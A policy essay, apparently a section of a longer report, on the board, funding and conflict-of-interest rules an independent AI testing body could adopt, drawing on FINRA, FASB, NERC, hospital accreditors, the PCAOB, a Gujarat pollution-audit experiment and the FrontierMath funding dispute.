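The Joint Commission leaves more of its board to outside groups than NERC or FASB does. In early 2025, the Joint Commission's *Board of Commissioners* listed 21 voting members. Seven were public or at-large members, one was the chief executive, and the other 13 seats (62%) were for the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association, the American College of Physicians, the American College of Surgeons and the American Dental Association.

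The associations choose their own representatives on the Joint Commission's board. Of five new commissioners reported in Becker's ASC Review (*The Joint Commission appoints 5 new board members*), the American Medical Association appointed two and the American Hospital Association one. The other two were a public member and an at-large member.

Doctors and dentists have their own interests and often disagree with hospital managers, so the 13 are not a hospital bloc. Still, six of the 21 people on the list were executives at hospitals or hospital systems at the time. One of them, Susan Fox, runs White Plains Hospital in New York and had recently served on the hospital association's board, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hospital leader named to Joint Commission Board*. An executive of HCA, a large hospital chain, has also chaired the Commission's board, according to Nashville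 Medical News' *Joint Commission names Jane Englebright, HCA Healthcare, as Board of Commissioners chair*.

The associations used to hold an even larger share of the seats. In 2008 the board had 29 members, including six public members, one nurse and the president, according to HME Business' *The Joint Commission Names Five New Board of Commissioners Members* (2008). That left 21 seats, or 72%, for the associations. The board has since become smaller and somewhat more independent, but the public members still cannot outvote the associations.

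Hospital executives know a lot about how hospitals go wrong, and the board's makeup alone doesn't prove that inspections are soft. But the public has to trust these executives to support tough inspections of hospitals. An AI tester with a board drawn mostly from AI trade associations would have the same problem, and would start without the Commission's long record.

### How thin a public majority can be

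FINRA gives the industry seats on its board but requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. The board has 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive. FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* bar public governors from having a material business relationship with a broker.

That majority is narrow. A winning vote requires 12 of the 23 votes, so if the ten industry governors vote together, they need only two more. If the chief executive sides with them, they need only one public governor.

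Absences can also give industry governors control of a vote, because governors cannot vote by proxy and a meeting can go ahead with only half of the public governors there. If four public governors miss a meeting that everyone else attends, the ten industry governors are a majority of the 19 people left.

Brokers do not always agree, and a small broker may object to a rule that a large one can easily afford. Large firms elect three of the industry governors, small firms elect three and mid-size firms elect one. The board appoints the other three from particular parts of the business, such as investment funds. These governors may not always vote together, but a board's rules have to work even in the worst case, when they do.

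The industry also helps choose the people who represent the public. A nominating committee with at least as many public as industry governors recommends candidates, but the whole board, including its industry governors, appoints them. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, argues that public governors who share the industry's outlook would provide only "a veneer of investor protection." PIABA's members have an interest in tougher rules for brokers, but the worry is reasonable. Someone who has spent a whole career at brokerages can become a public governor a year after leaving, as long as no material business ties remain.

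A board with a public majority may still choose a chair from the industry. FINRA reports that Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, has chaired its board since February 2025 and that his fellow governors re-elected him in 2026. The chair's formal powers are modest, mainly running meetings and adding items to the agenda, but which issues a board discusses can matter as much as how it votes.

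Governors serve three-year terms and can serve no more than two in a row. The board can replace its chair by a majority vote of all governors. It can also end a governor's term early if that person no longer fits the seat's category and staying on would upset the required balance. The board could use this power to remove a public governor who takes a job at a brokerage, but not one who only becomes too friendly with brokers.

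### Designing an AI board

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for an AI board of this kind. Developers would elect the industry members, and independent members would outnumber them by two or three. Members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board itself could remove them. Thomas wants this partly because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies but could not dismiss the board of a private nonprofit.

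If independent members outnumber industry members by only two or three, a united industry side would need just two independents to form a majority, however large the board is. If they outnumber them by six, as on a board with nine independents and three industry members, it would need four. AI developers compete fiercely and would often disagree, but they would probably unite against a rule that was expensive for all of them.

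Thomas's removal rule has a similar weakness. It protects members from the president, but if a simple majority of the board could remove someone, the industry members and two allies could remove an independent member who opposed them. A safer rule would allow removal only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and only if a majority of the other independent members agreed.

Thomas would also require each new independent member to win majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents. The aim is to find people developers respect, because a tester they despise will struggle to get candid answers from them. But this would give developers a stronger veto than NERC's members have. On a board with three industry members, any two could block every candidate known for being tough. A better compromise might be to let developers comment on candidates and publish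 their objections, but leave the choice to people with no stake in it.

Developers may not need votes on the board. FASB hears from companies and auditors through an advisory council of at least 20 people, in which no profession may dominate. An AI tester could have a similar council, where developers could point out tests that don't work and rules that would be needlessly expensive. The main argument against this is that developers can refuse access to their models, and they may be less willing to cooperate with a board on which they have no vote. That is a real drawback while testing is voluntary, but if the law required developers to cooperate, there would be much less reason to give them seats.

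### Where independent experts could come from

Few people know frontier AI well without having worked for a company that builds it. Even METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Barring anyone who has ever worked for a developer from the board would exclude many of the best candidates, including people who left because they thought their employer was careless.

FASB's approach seems more realistic. An AI board could accept former developer staff if they worked for the board full-time and sold any shares in AI companies. If members served a single long term, as FASB's chair does, they would not need to please anyone to be reappointed. They might still hope for a well-paid job at a developer afterwards, so the conditions of appointment would have to cover that too.

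Allen and Ramanna's results suggest that cutting financial ties does not change how people think. If four of seven members had spent their careers at the same AI company, they might share its view of which dangers are serious, even if none had money at stake. The body could limit how many members come from any one developer, and perhaps from developers in general.

Board members could also come from outside the companies that make AI models. Government testers at CAISI and AISI have examined frontier models. Cybersecurity researchers and biologists at national laboratories understand some of the worst ways people could misuse AI. Banks, hospitals and insurers that depend on AI have technical staff who have seen it fail. The Joint Commission's board includes Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Someone with that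 background could be just as useful to an AI testing body.

How much technical knowledge board members need depends on what they decide. Thomas thinks staff should draft the rules and run the tests, while the board approves rules and settles disputes. Its members would then need to understand AI well, but good judgment and a willingness to challenge people would matter more than scientific fame. If the board had to decide whether a worrying test result was real, members without deep technical knowledge would have to rely on their staff or on the developer's explanation.

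FASB's two tiers offer a way to use a small supply of experts well. Trustees from law, public health, finance and other safety fields could make the appointments and protect the body's independence. Below them, perhaps five or seven full-time experts could make the technical decisions. Thomas puts the pay of a top AI engineer at about $1 million a year, so seven experts at that rate would cost $7 million, compared with CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. Still, it is easier to find seven such people than to fill a board of 23.

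Choosing the first trustees needs special care because there is no sitting board to do it. Thomas suggests that Congress name the first independent members in the law or set up a selection committee that includes government and civil society as well as industry. If developers founded the body, they would probably pick the first trustees, who would then pick their successors. Accounting's experience suggests that early arrangements can last a long time. The Foundation dates from 1972, and 24 years later the head of the SEC was still asking it for a majority of trustees who would represent the public.

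## Paying for the body

Even a well-chosen board will hesitate to publish a harsh report if the firm it criticizes can cut off its funding. FASB, NERC and the hospital accreditors raise money in different ways, and the differences matter most when a payer wants to leave.

### Donations, compulsory fees and client fees

FASB used to rely on contributions. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced them with an accounting support fee, a compulsory annual charge on public companies. According to the SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025), the law was meant to give FASB an "independent, stable source of funding." FASB can still earn money in other ways, such as selling publications, if the SEC judges that this doesn't threaten its independence. Its parent foundation has told the SEC that it accepts no contributions from the accounting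 profession.

In 2024, 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9 million in fees to support FASB, according to CFO Dive (2026). The average was about $4,900, but fees depend on market value, so the largest companies pay far more than small ones. Publicly traded companies must pay, and losing a typical payer would barely affect FASB's budget. Total fees fell to $32.8 million in 2025 and by another 11% in 2026, to roughly $29 million. FASB's budgeted expenses fell only slightly, from just over $56 million to $55.3 million, so fees now cover only a little over half of them.

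Electricity users pay for NERC through their bills, mostly without knowing it. NERC charges utilities according to how much electricity their customers use, and the utilities pass on the cost. FERC has to approve NERC's budget each year. It accepted the 2026 budgets of NERC and the six regional entities in October 2025, according to WECC, the regional entity for the western grid.

Utilities cannot opt out of NERC's charges, but they can object to them. In July 2026 the American Public Power Association (2026) and two allied groups objected that the charges would reach $153 million by 2029, up from $78 million in 2022. They asked NERC to hold annual increases slightly below 10% instead of the planned 10.3%, to look for duplicated work and to show what its big investments achieve. The limit they requested was modest, since increases of 9.9% a year would still bring the 2029 charges to about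 $151 million. But these groups' members also have representatives on the committee that elects NERC's trustees, which gives the trustees a reason to listen to them regardless of how good their arguments are.

Fines are another possible source of money. When FERC accepted the 2026 budgets, it also waived one of NERC's rules on the use of penalty money, as RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver* reported. If an AI testing body gained the power to fine developers, it should not depend on the fines for funding, because depending on them would give it a reason to find violations whenever it ran short of money.

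Hospital accreditors charge the hospitals they inspect, so they lose a fee when a hospital switches to a rival accreditor. Losing one hospital matters little to the Joint Commission because it has thousands of others, though a reputation for harshness could drive many away at once. Losing one client would do much more harm to an AI tester funded by client fees, since it might have only six.

### The power to approve the budget

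A compulsory fee protects a body from the firms that pay it, but it gives power to whoever sets the fee. The SEC has that power over the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms. In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and an 18.4% cut in the fee that supports it. The chair's pay fell by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and the other board members' pay fell by 42%, to about $317,000 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*).

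The SEC did not have to overrule the PCAOB to get these cuts, because the PCAOB's board had voted for them unanimously in December. But the SEC had weighed in before that vote. In July its chair, Paul Atkins, announced that he expected the SEC to examine board members' pay when it reviewed the budget. As a commissioner in 2007, he had voted against a PCAOB budget because it raised those salaries by 3.3%. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes how the SEC gave the PCAOB general guidance, had its staff review a draft budget, and sent a "passback" letter about three weeks before the board voted.

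It is unclear how much the cuts will weaken the PCAOB. Its 2025 spending was already running about 6% below budget, so the real reduction is closer to 4%. Christina Ho, a departing board member, wanted a deeper cut, noting that the budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025. The PCAOB planned to end 2026 with 817 staff, down from 864. But some close observers thought the SEC wanted to squeeze the PCAOB's enforcement, according to CFO Dive. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, said that FASB's overseers want it to do more with less, while the PCAOB's want it to "do less with less." The PCAOB had also just survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025).

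A pay cut like this could do more damage to an AI tester. The $1 million a year that Thomas allows for a top AI engineer is roughly three times what the PCAOB's chair now earns. An overseer who disliked an AI body's findings could cut pay until the body was unable to hire, without changing its board or its rules.

Thomas suggests that the law set a minimum and a maximum for the body's income. A minimum seems essential, and it would also help to require the overseer to approve several years' funding at once and publish its reasons for any cut. A general statement that the body may pay well is not enough. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already authorizes the PCAOB to match private-sector salaries, as board member Kara Stein pointed out before the vote.

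Federal budget rules can also apply to a private body's fees. The White House budget office treats the PCAOB's budget as subject to sequestration, a system of automatic federal spending cuts, even though companies and brokers fund the PCAOB. The PCAOB therefore had to hold back $20.6 million in 2026. The effect was small because the $22.8 million held back in 2025 became available again, but a new AI body with no reserves could struggle in its first year. The budget office has applied the same rule to FASB's fee, so a law creating an AI body should say whether the body's income is exempt.

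### What happened when pollution auditors no longer worked for their clients

The best evidence on how payment affects an inspector's honesty comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants have had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The regulator can fine a plant or cut off its electricity, and it can strike off auditors who file false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants typically paid about $480 for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around $800. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

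Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
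- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

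The researchers also had the colleges remeasure pollution at some of the plants still under the old system, to check how honestly its auditors reported. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported only 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, which looks less suspicious than a very low number.

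Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network behind the experiment. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the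 limit. Honest reports changed the behavior of plants that had reason to fear the regulator's response. An AI tester's reports would probably have a similarly limited effect on developers if no one acted on them.

The experiment cannot show which part of the new system produced the results, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled payment and rechecks together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor could collect the higher fee and still make up the numbers if there were no rechecks. Without random assignment, an auditor known to be lenient would still attract business.

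The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, pollution reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

The central pool also differed from any likely AI fund because the researchers raised the money for it, so the experiment did not test a fund that polluters paid into. When Gujarat adopted the reform permanently in 2015, it made plants pay a fixed price and used software to assign auditors at random, according to J-PAL. Duflo and colleagues warn that two years may be too short to reveal some problems, such as auditors colluding with the people who recheck their work.

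For AI, the experiment supports not letting developers choose their testers or set the fees, and having someone repeat a sample of the tests. Annual random assignment might not suit AI, though, because a tester might need months to understand a developer's safeguards. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an inspector needs time to learn a client's business, such as financial auditing.

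### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR takes no money from AI companies, and it can no longer accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier appeal for funds, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from developers' staff, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the gifts below half of its funding.

METR's donors include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It also has support from Britain's AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. Donors can influence a tester too. Those who give because they fear an AI catastrophe might prefer one that finds danger, so a body that relies on philanthropy needs a varied set of donors.

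Barnes also lists the free use of developers' models among METR's conflicting incentives. Paying the normal price would help with models already on sale, but an unreleased model has no price, and the developer can refuse access whatever the tester offers. Legally requiring developers to provide the model and the computing needed to test it would solve more of the problem, because access would no longer be a favor.

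Philanthropy may also be too small and irregular for a permanent body. Barnes says METR's recruiting is partly limited by its fundraising, because it competes for staff with AI companies whose pay has risen sharply. Other groups combine donations with paid work for clients. *Our Funding* describes this arrangement at Epoch AI, which publishes data and research on AI. Client work raises money without a new law, but clients who can take their business elsewhere have some of the leverage that hospitals have over accreditors.

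Government testers don't have to please donors or clients, but they depend on politicians. CAISI's budget is less than a fifth of FASB's.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial money. A shared fund would make it harder for one developer to punish a tester that criticized it. But unless the law required them to contribute, developers as a group could still let the fund shrink if they disliked what it paid for. Pooled funding is also only one part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

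### Should developers hire their own referees?

Some proposals would instead have developers choose and pay their own verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verification organizations. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program that allows up to five such bodies, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it from liability. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that verifiers would have a financial reason to be lenient with the companies paying them.

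The essay's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger of an AI model it covers, so it has a reason to examine the model closely before setting a price. It also gains if the developer becomes safer after buying the policy. LawAI points to car insurers, which offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive. By contrast, a verifier that misses a danger may lose its reputation or its license, but it doesn't normally pay the victims.

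Some of the advocates have a stake in the idea. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a longer study of it, is by someone at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company did not fund the research.

A practical objection is that insurers don't know enough about AI to do this job. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. They therefore cannot tell which customers are riskiest, or which will become careless once insured. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never built a good way to verify their customers' security.

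That objection applies mostly to the many businesses that use AI. An insurer with six frontier developers as customers could afford to inspect each one. But six customers are too few to spread the cost of a disaster, and insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base a price. Insurers also compete for customers, so one could win business by asking few questions and collect premiums for years before a disaster proved it wrong.

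Trout (2024) proposes that government take over the risks that private insurers cannot bear. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a federal program and pay fees based on how dangerous their models are. That would reward safer developers without relying on an insurer's finances. But Trout acknowledges that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe either, so the threat of having to pay is weakest for the worst outcomes.

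Either scheme would still need someone to measure the risk, because an insurer or a federal program could charge a careless developer more only if it had good evidence of carelessness. Compulsory insurance could therefore give an AI testing body more customers for its reports, but it could not replace the testing.

Supporters of licensed verifiers can reply that the present system is worse. A commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that the public has no independent way to tell a developer with excellent safety from a mediocre one, since the companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing. It contrasts them with aircraft makers, drug companies and public companies, none of which have the final say on their own results.

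Public companies hire and pay their own auditors, however, and after Enron Congress decided that those auditors needed an inspector. Clients also normally pay for audits, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market for outside audits in which the audited firm did not hire the auditor directly. A verifier paid by a developer would probably still catch some problems that the developer missed or ignored. But the bill could have developers pay while a public authority assigns the verifier and sets its fee. Gujarat's permanent scheme does this for audits that involve thousands of dollars less than a developer would spend on testing, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

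### Splitting a $60 million bill

Suppose an AI testing body needs $60 million a year, slightly more than FASB does. If it spent three-quarters of that on staff, as the PCAOB does, it could employ about 45 people at $1 million each. The main choice is how to divide the cost among its funders.

Six developers could each pay $10 million. They could also pay in proportion to revenue. If the largest had 40% of the six companies' combined revenue and the smallest had 2%, they would pay $24 million and $1.2 million. The third option is Thomas's levy on computing, which sellers of computing power would pay and pass on to all their customers. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.03% would raise the full $60 million. If the largest developer accounted for a tenth of that spending, it would bear $6 million of the cost.

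These numbers are invented, but they show what would happen if the largest developer stopped paying:

| Method | Largest developer's share | Money left if it stops paying | Increase for everyone else to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10 million | $50 million | 20% |
| Shares by revenue | $24 million | $36 million | 67% |
| Levy on computing | $6 million | $54 million | 11% |

Equal shares limit the power of the largest developer, but the smallest would pay more than eight times what it would under a revenue formula. That might keep new companies out of the market. Shares by revenue are fairer, but they let one company remove two-fifths of the budget. This is dangerous when only six companies pay, though the same formula would do little harm at FASB, where thousands do.

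The levy performs best here partly because the largest developer is assumed to buy only a tenth of all computing. If it bought 30%, its departure would cost the body $18 million. The levy would also be harder for a developer to avoid, because quitting the testing body would not remove the charge from its computing bills. The developer would have to move its computing to a supplier outside the levy, perhaps abroad, or build its own data centers. The law would therefore have to count computing that a company supplies to itself.

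Computing sellers would become the new weak point. If one of them collected 30% of the levy and withheld it, the body would lose $18 million even if every developer was willing to pay. Some of the largest sellers, such as Google and Microsoft, also build AI models. The levy would have to be a legal debt that a public authority could collect, rather than a voluntary contribution from the sellers.

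Until such a law exists, a body that relies on voluntary payments could ask developers to commit for several years and pay in advance. It could also build a reserve, as NERC does. Under the revenue formula, a $24 million reserve would cover the largest developer's share for one year, giving the body time to publish an unwelcome report and look for other funding.

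## Controlling conflicts of interest

A testing body with secure funding can still have reasons to go easy on a developer. Its staff may have personal conflicts, such as owning the developer's shares or hoping for a job there. If the body also sells the developer advice, it has a commercial conflict. An informational conflict arises when the developer controls what the testers see or publish. Even honest testers can then mislead the public, because they may not know what they missed.

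### Selling shares before taking office

FASB tries to remove personal conflicts before a member starts work. According to Lugo, finalists for a seat may have to list everything they own, sign a statement that it meets the rules, and sell anything that could look like a conflict. Such conflicts can include shares in individual companies and financial ties to firms that prepare, audit or depend on company accounts. Most publicly traded companies fit that description, so the rules steer members toward broad investment funds. Monitoring for conflicts continues throughout a member's term.

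Conflicts can come from members' careers as well as their investments. FASB's 2011 rules restrict financial obligations between members and their former employers or clients. A former audit partner whose old firm still owes them money has a reason to want that firm to do well, even if they don't plan to return. The rules also restrict any understanding about a future job. The trustees' policies on investments and outside activities extend to FASB's staff, who do much of the research behind the standards.

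The International Accounting Standards Board, FASB's global counterpart, relies more on disclosure and recusal. Its members generally declare an interest and step aside from the decision it affects, instead of selling their holdings beforehand. Recusal works well for decisions about a single company, such as whether to fine it, but is more awkward for general rules, because a new standard on leases affects thousands of companies. A member with shares in a dozen retailers would have to sit out the whole project or take part with money at stake.

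NERC bars its independent trustees from working for the companies it oversees. This deals with the most obvious conflict and does little to limit recruitment, because retired utility executives remain eligible. But a ban on current employment does not by itself prevent trustees from holding utility pensions or shares. The 2005 law also requires NERC to have rules that assure its independence from the grid's owners, operators and users. This duty applies to the whole organization, including staff as well as trustees.

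FASB's approach is the most demanding for candidates. They may have to rearrange their savings and give up outside roles, and the job is full-time in Norwalk, Connecticut. It is hard to know how many good people these requirements deter, since they never apply. Disclosure and recusal probably deter fewer people, but when members recuse themselves, the body loses their votes on the subjects they know best.

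### Inspectors with a second job

Hospital accreditors could not easily copy FASB, because they want inspectors who still practice. A nurse may work at one hospital and inspect others. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) allows this, but it recently found two cases in which an inspector also worked for a facility that the inspector's accreditor was accrediting. In one, the inspector had an administrative job at a rehabilitation facility, and the accreditor had not told CMS. *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts* (CMS, 2026) describes both cases and sets out new rules that take effect on June 16, 2027.

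Under those rules, anyone at an accreditor who has had a tie to a facility in the past two years may not help inspect it, influence the result or see the records. A relative's tie counts too, and relatives include a grandparent's spouse. One critic imagined an inspector in Washington whose brother-in-law in Georgia had bought a stake in a surgery center in Tennessee. In the example, she sees him only every other Thanksgiving. CMS replied that it could not hold people responsible for ties they didn't know about, but that they must take reasonable steps to find out.

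The ban applies to an accreditor's owners, inspectors and other employees. It does not mention board members, although CMS notes that they usually have ties to facilities their organization accredits. The written rule will therefore be stricter for a part-time nurse who works for the accreditor than for a hospital chief executive on its board.

### Selling advice to the hospitals it inspects

Since 1986 the Joint Commission has had a nonprofit affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, that advises hospitals. A hospital can therefore pay the affiliate for help in meeting the Commission's standards and pay the Commission to judge whether it meets them. Senators Chuck Grassley and Max Baucus and Representative Pete Stark wrote to question this arrangement (Senate Finance Committee, 2006). They doubted that the Commission could judge hospitals independently while its affiliate profited from advising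 them.

The Joint Commission and Joint Commission Resources (JCR) kept a firewall between them, a set of rules to stop them from sharing information about particular hospitals. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation*, a review completed in 2006, described their relationship and the steps they had taken to prevent improper sharing. GAO concluded that they had made progress but that continued monitoring was warranted, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *GAO wants continued monitoring of Joint Commission/JCR firewall*.

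The Joint Commission and its affiliate still shared directors, with nine of the affiliate's 17 also sitting on the Commission's board, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *Stark*. The affiliate ran all of the Commission's publications and educational activities, and Medicare did not oversee it.

GAO examined the relationship and the safeguards, not inspection results. Its review therefore provides little evidence about whether consulting clients got easier inspections, though it is sometimes cited as proof that the firewall worked. Even if a firewall can keep an inspector from learning that a hospital is a client, the nine people who sit on both boards still know that consulting brings in money.

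### Medicare's limits on paid consulting

In 2018 Medicare asked the public for evidence on whether accreditors favored their consulting clients. The 128 comments split roughly in half on whether there was a conflict of interest. Those who saw no conflict were mainly accreditors and the facilities that used their consulting. Individuals, provider associations, medical advocacy groups and one accreditor did see a conflict.

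Medicare proposed limits in February 2024 and published the final version in June 2026. They apply to nine accreditors, which between them inspect more than 9,000 Medicare providers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*. Four of the nine sell consulting. From June 2027 an accreditor may not sell it to a facility:

- before the facility's first inspection
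- in the 12 months before each later inspection
- in response to a complaint that the accreditor received about the facility

An accreditor that sells consulting must also run that business through a separate division or company with its own staff, and the accreditor's inspectors may not promote the consulting to the facilities they inspect. Medicare can withdraw its approval of an accreditor that sells consulting at a time when the rules forbid it.

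CMS argues that an accreditor that also sells consulting might overlook a client's faults to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate other hospitals' faults to win consulting clients.

Accreditors and hospitals replied that nobody understands the standards better than the organization that wrote them, and that hospitals need help most just before an inspection. Several commenters said firewalls already dealt with the problem, and one pointed out that GAO had reviewed its firewall and raised no concerns. CMS answered that hospitals can hire an outside consultant, or another accreditor, at any time. It also judged that firewalls were not enough, because favoritism could affect the final accreditation decision even if the inspection was fair.

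CMS conceded one objection, that the consulting staff can't stop advising a hospital a year before its inspection unless they know when the inspection is due, which they would have to learn from the accreditation staff, across the firewall. Complaints make the problem worse, because the consulting staff may not sell a hospital help in response to a complaint, but the firewall forbids the accreditation staff to tell them that a complaint exists. A complete ban on advising accredited hospitals would be easier to follow, because the consulting staff would need only a list of those hospitals.

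The final rule is also narrower than the proposal, which treated almost any education sold for a fee as consulting. The final version covers practice inspections of a particular facility that include a written report and help fixing the faults, but not workshops open to anyone. The largest gap is in the timing, which lets an accreditor find faults at a hospital in June, start selling it help to fix them in July, keep advising it for two years and then evaluate the result.

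Medicare's case rests mainly on incentives and a few incidents. For example, one facility complained that its accreditor's inspection staff had aggressively marketed consulting to it. This justifies caution, but it doesn't show how often consulting changes a result. CMS itself said it had seen no evidence that larger facilities that buy consulting consistently do better in inspections than smaller ones that don't. The new rule lets Medicare demand lists of consulting clients, with dates. Medicare could use these lists to compare clients' results with those of similar hospitals and with what government inspectors find.

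An AI testing body should go further than Medicare and sell nothing to the developers it tests. That would rule out practice evaluations, advice on safeguards and custom test questions for use in training. The body would lose income, and developers would lose paid help from the people who know the tests best. It could replace some of that help by publishing free guidance for every developer. Five of the nine accreditors under Medicare's rule operate without selling consulting, although at least one of them has hundreds of clients, far more than an AI tester would have.

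### A math test that OpenAI owned

AI has already had a dispute that involved both commercial and informational conflicts. In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test) of very hard math problems. It did not disclose at the time that OpenAI had paid for it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

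Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch, but OpenAI did not agree until it was about to announce its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Epoch then named its sponsor without explaining who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know that an AI company was paying, although the contract would have allowed Epoch to tell them this.

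Epoch said in January 2025, in reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that it should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. It also disclosed that OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported him saying that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still in development.

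None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it had, and for a time they didn't know they had any reason to ask.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish this information without being asked. The holdout set is the stronger safeguard because it lets Epoch check a score instead of relying on a promise. But with 50 problems, it can detect only large differences. Suppose a model solves 75 of the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI can see (30%) and ten of the 50 in the holdout set (20%). Luck alone would produce a gap that big more than one time in ten. If the model solved only five of the 50, luck would be an unlikely explanation.

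OpenAI would also receive the holdout questions, though not the solutions, and a determined company could pay mathematicians to solve them. A tester that wants a secure holdout should own it, keep both the questions and the answers private, and replace any questions it has run on a developer's computers.

### Contracts that limit what testers can find or say

A developer can influence the result of a test it doesn't own by limiting the time available, for instance by handing over a model on Monday and releasing it on Friday. Testers might then confirm that the model can find one kind of software flaw but have no time to learn whether it can combine several flaws into an attack. If the testers report only that they found no such ability, readers may be reassured without realizing how short the test was.

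Limits on access can do the same, for instance if testers never get the model with its safeguards off or can't read its written reasoning. The developer might also give testers an early version and release a different one.

Contracts can also restrict what a tester publishes. The mildest clauses let the developer remove trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. Others might require the developer's consent before the tester publishes anything, or even discloses that the test took place. A consent clause can distort the public record even if every published report is accurate, because the developer could approve eight favorable reports and block two unfavorable ones.

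METR's arrangement with four developers in early 2026 was better than that, because the developers could withhold particular evidence but could not edit METR's conclusions. Epoch's contract let it publish scores, including OpenAI's, but restricted sharing of the problems, which made the scores hard for others to check.

An AI testing body's contract with a developer could guarantee a minimum testing period that starts only when the promised access works. The developer would have 14 days to request the removal of specific secrets or dangerous details, but would have no say over the findings. An outside referee would settle disputes over removals. The report would list the testing time allowed, the version tested, any access refused and a general description of what the developer had removed.

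The main drawback is that some developers would refuse to sign while testing is voluntary, and the body would have to choose between a restricted test and no test. A restricted test can still be worth doing if the body states the restrictions prominently in its report, but it should turn down any contract that lets a developer suppress the result or hide who paid.

### Rules for AI testing staff

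Developers pay many of their staff partly in shares, so people who move from a developer to a testing body may have much of their wealth in that company. Recusing them from testing that company would not solve the problem, because there are only six frontier developers and someone who owns shares in one could gain from a harsh report on any of the other five. A testing body could, for example, require staff to sell all shares and options in frontier developers before they start. If there is no buyer yet, a trustee would sell the holdings at the first opportunity, and the employee would work only on general methods until then.

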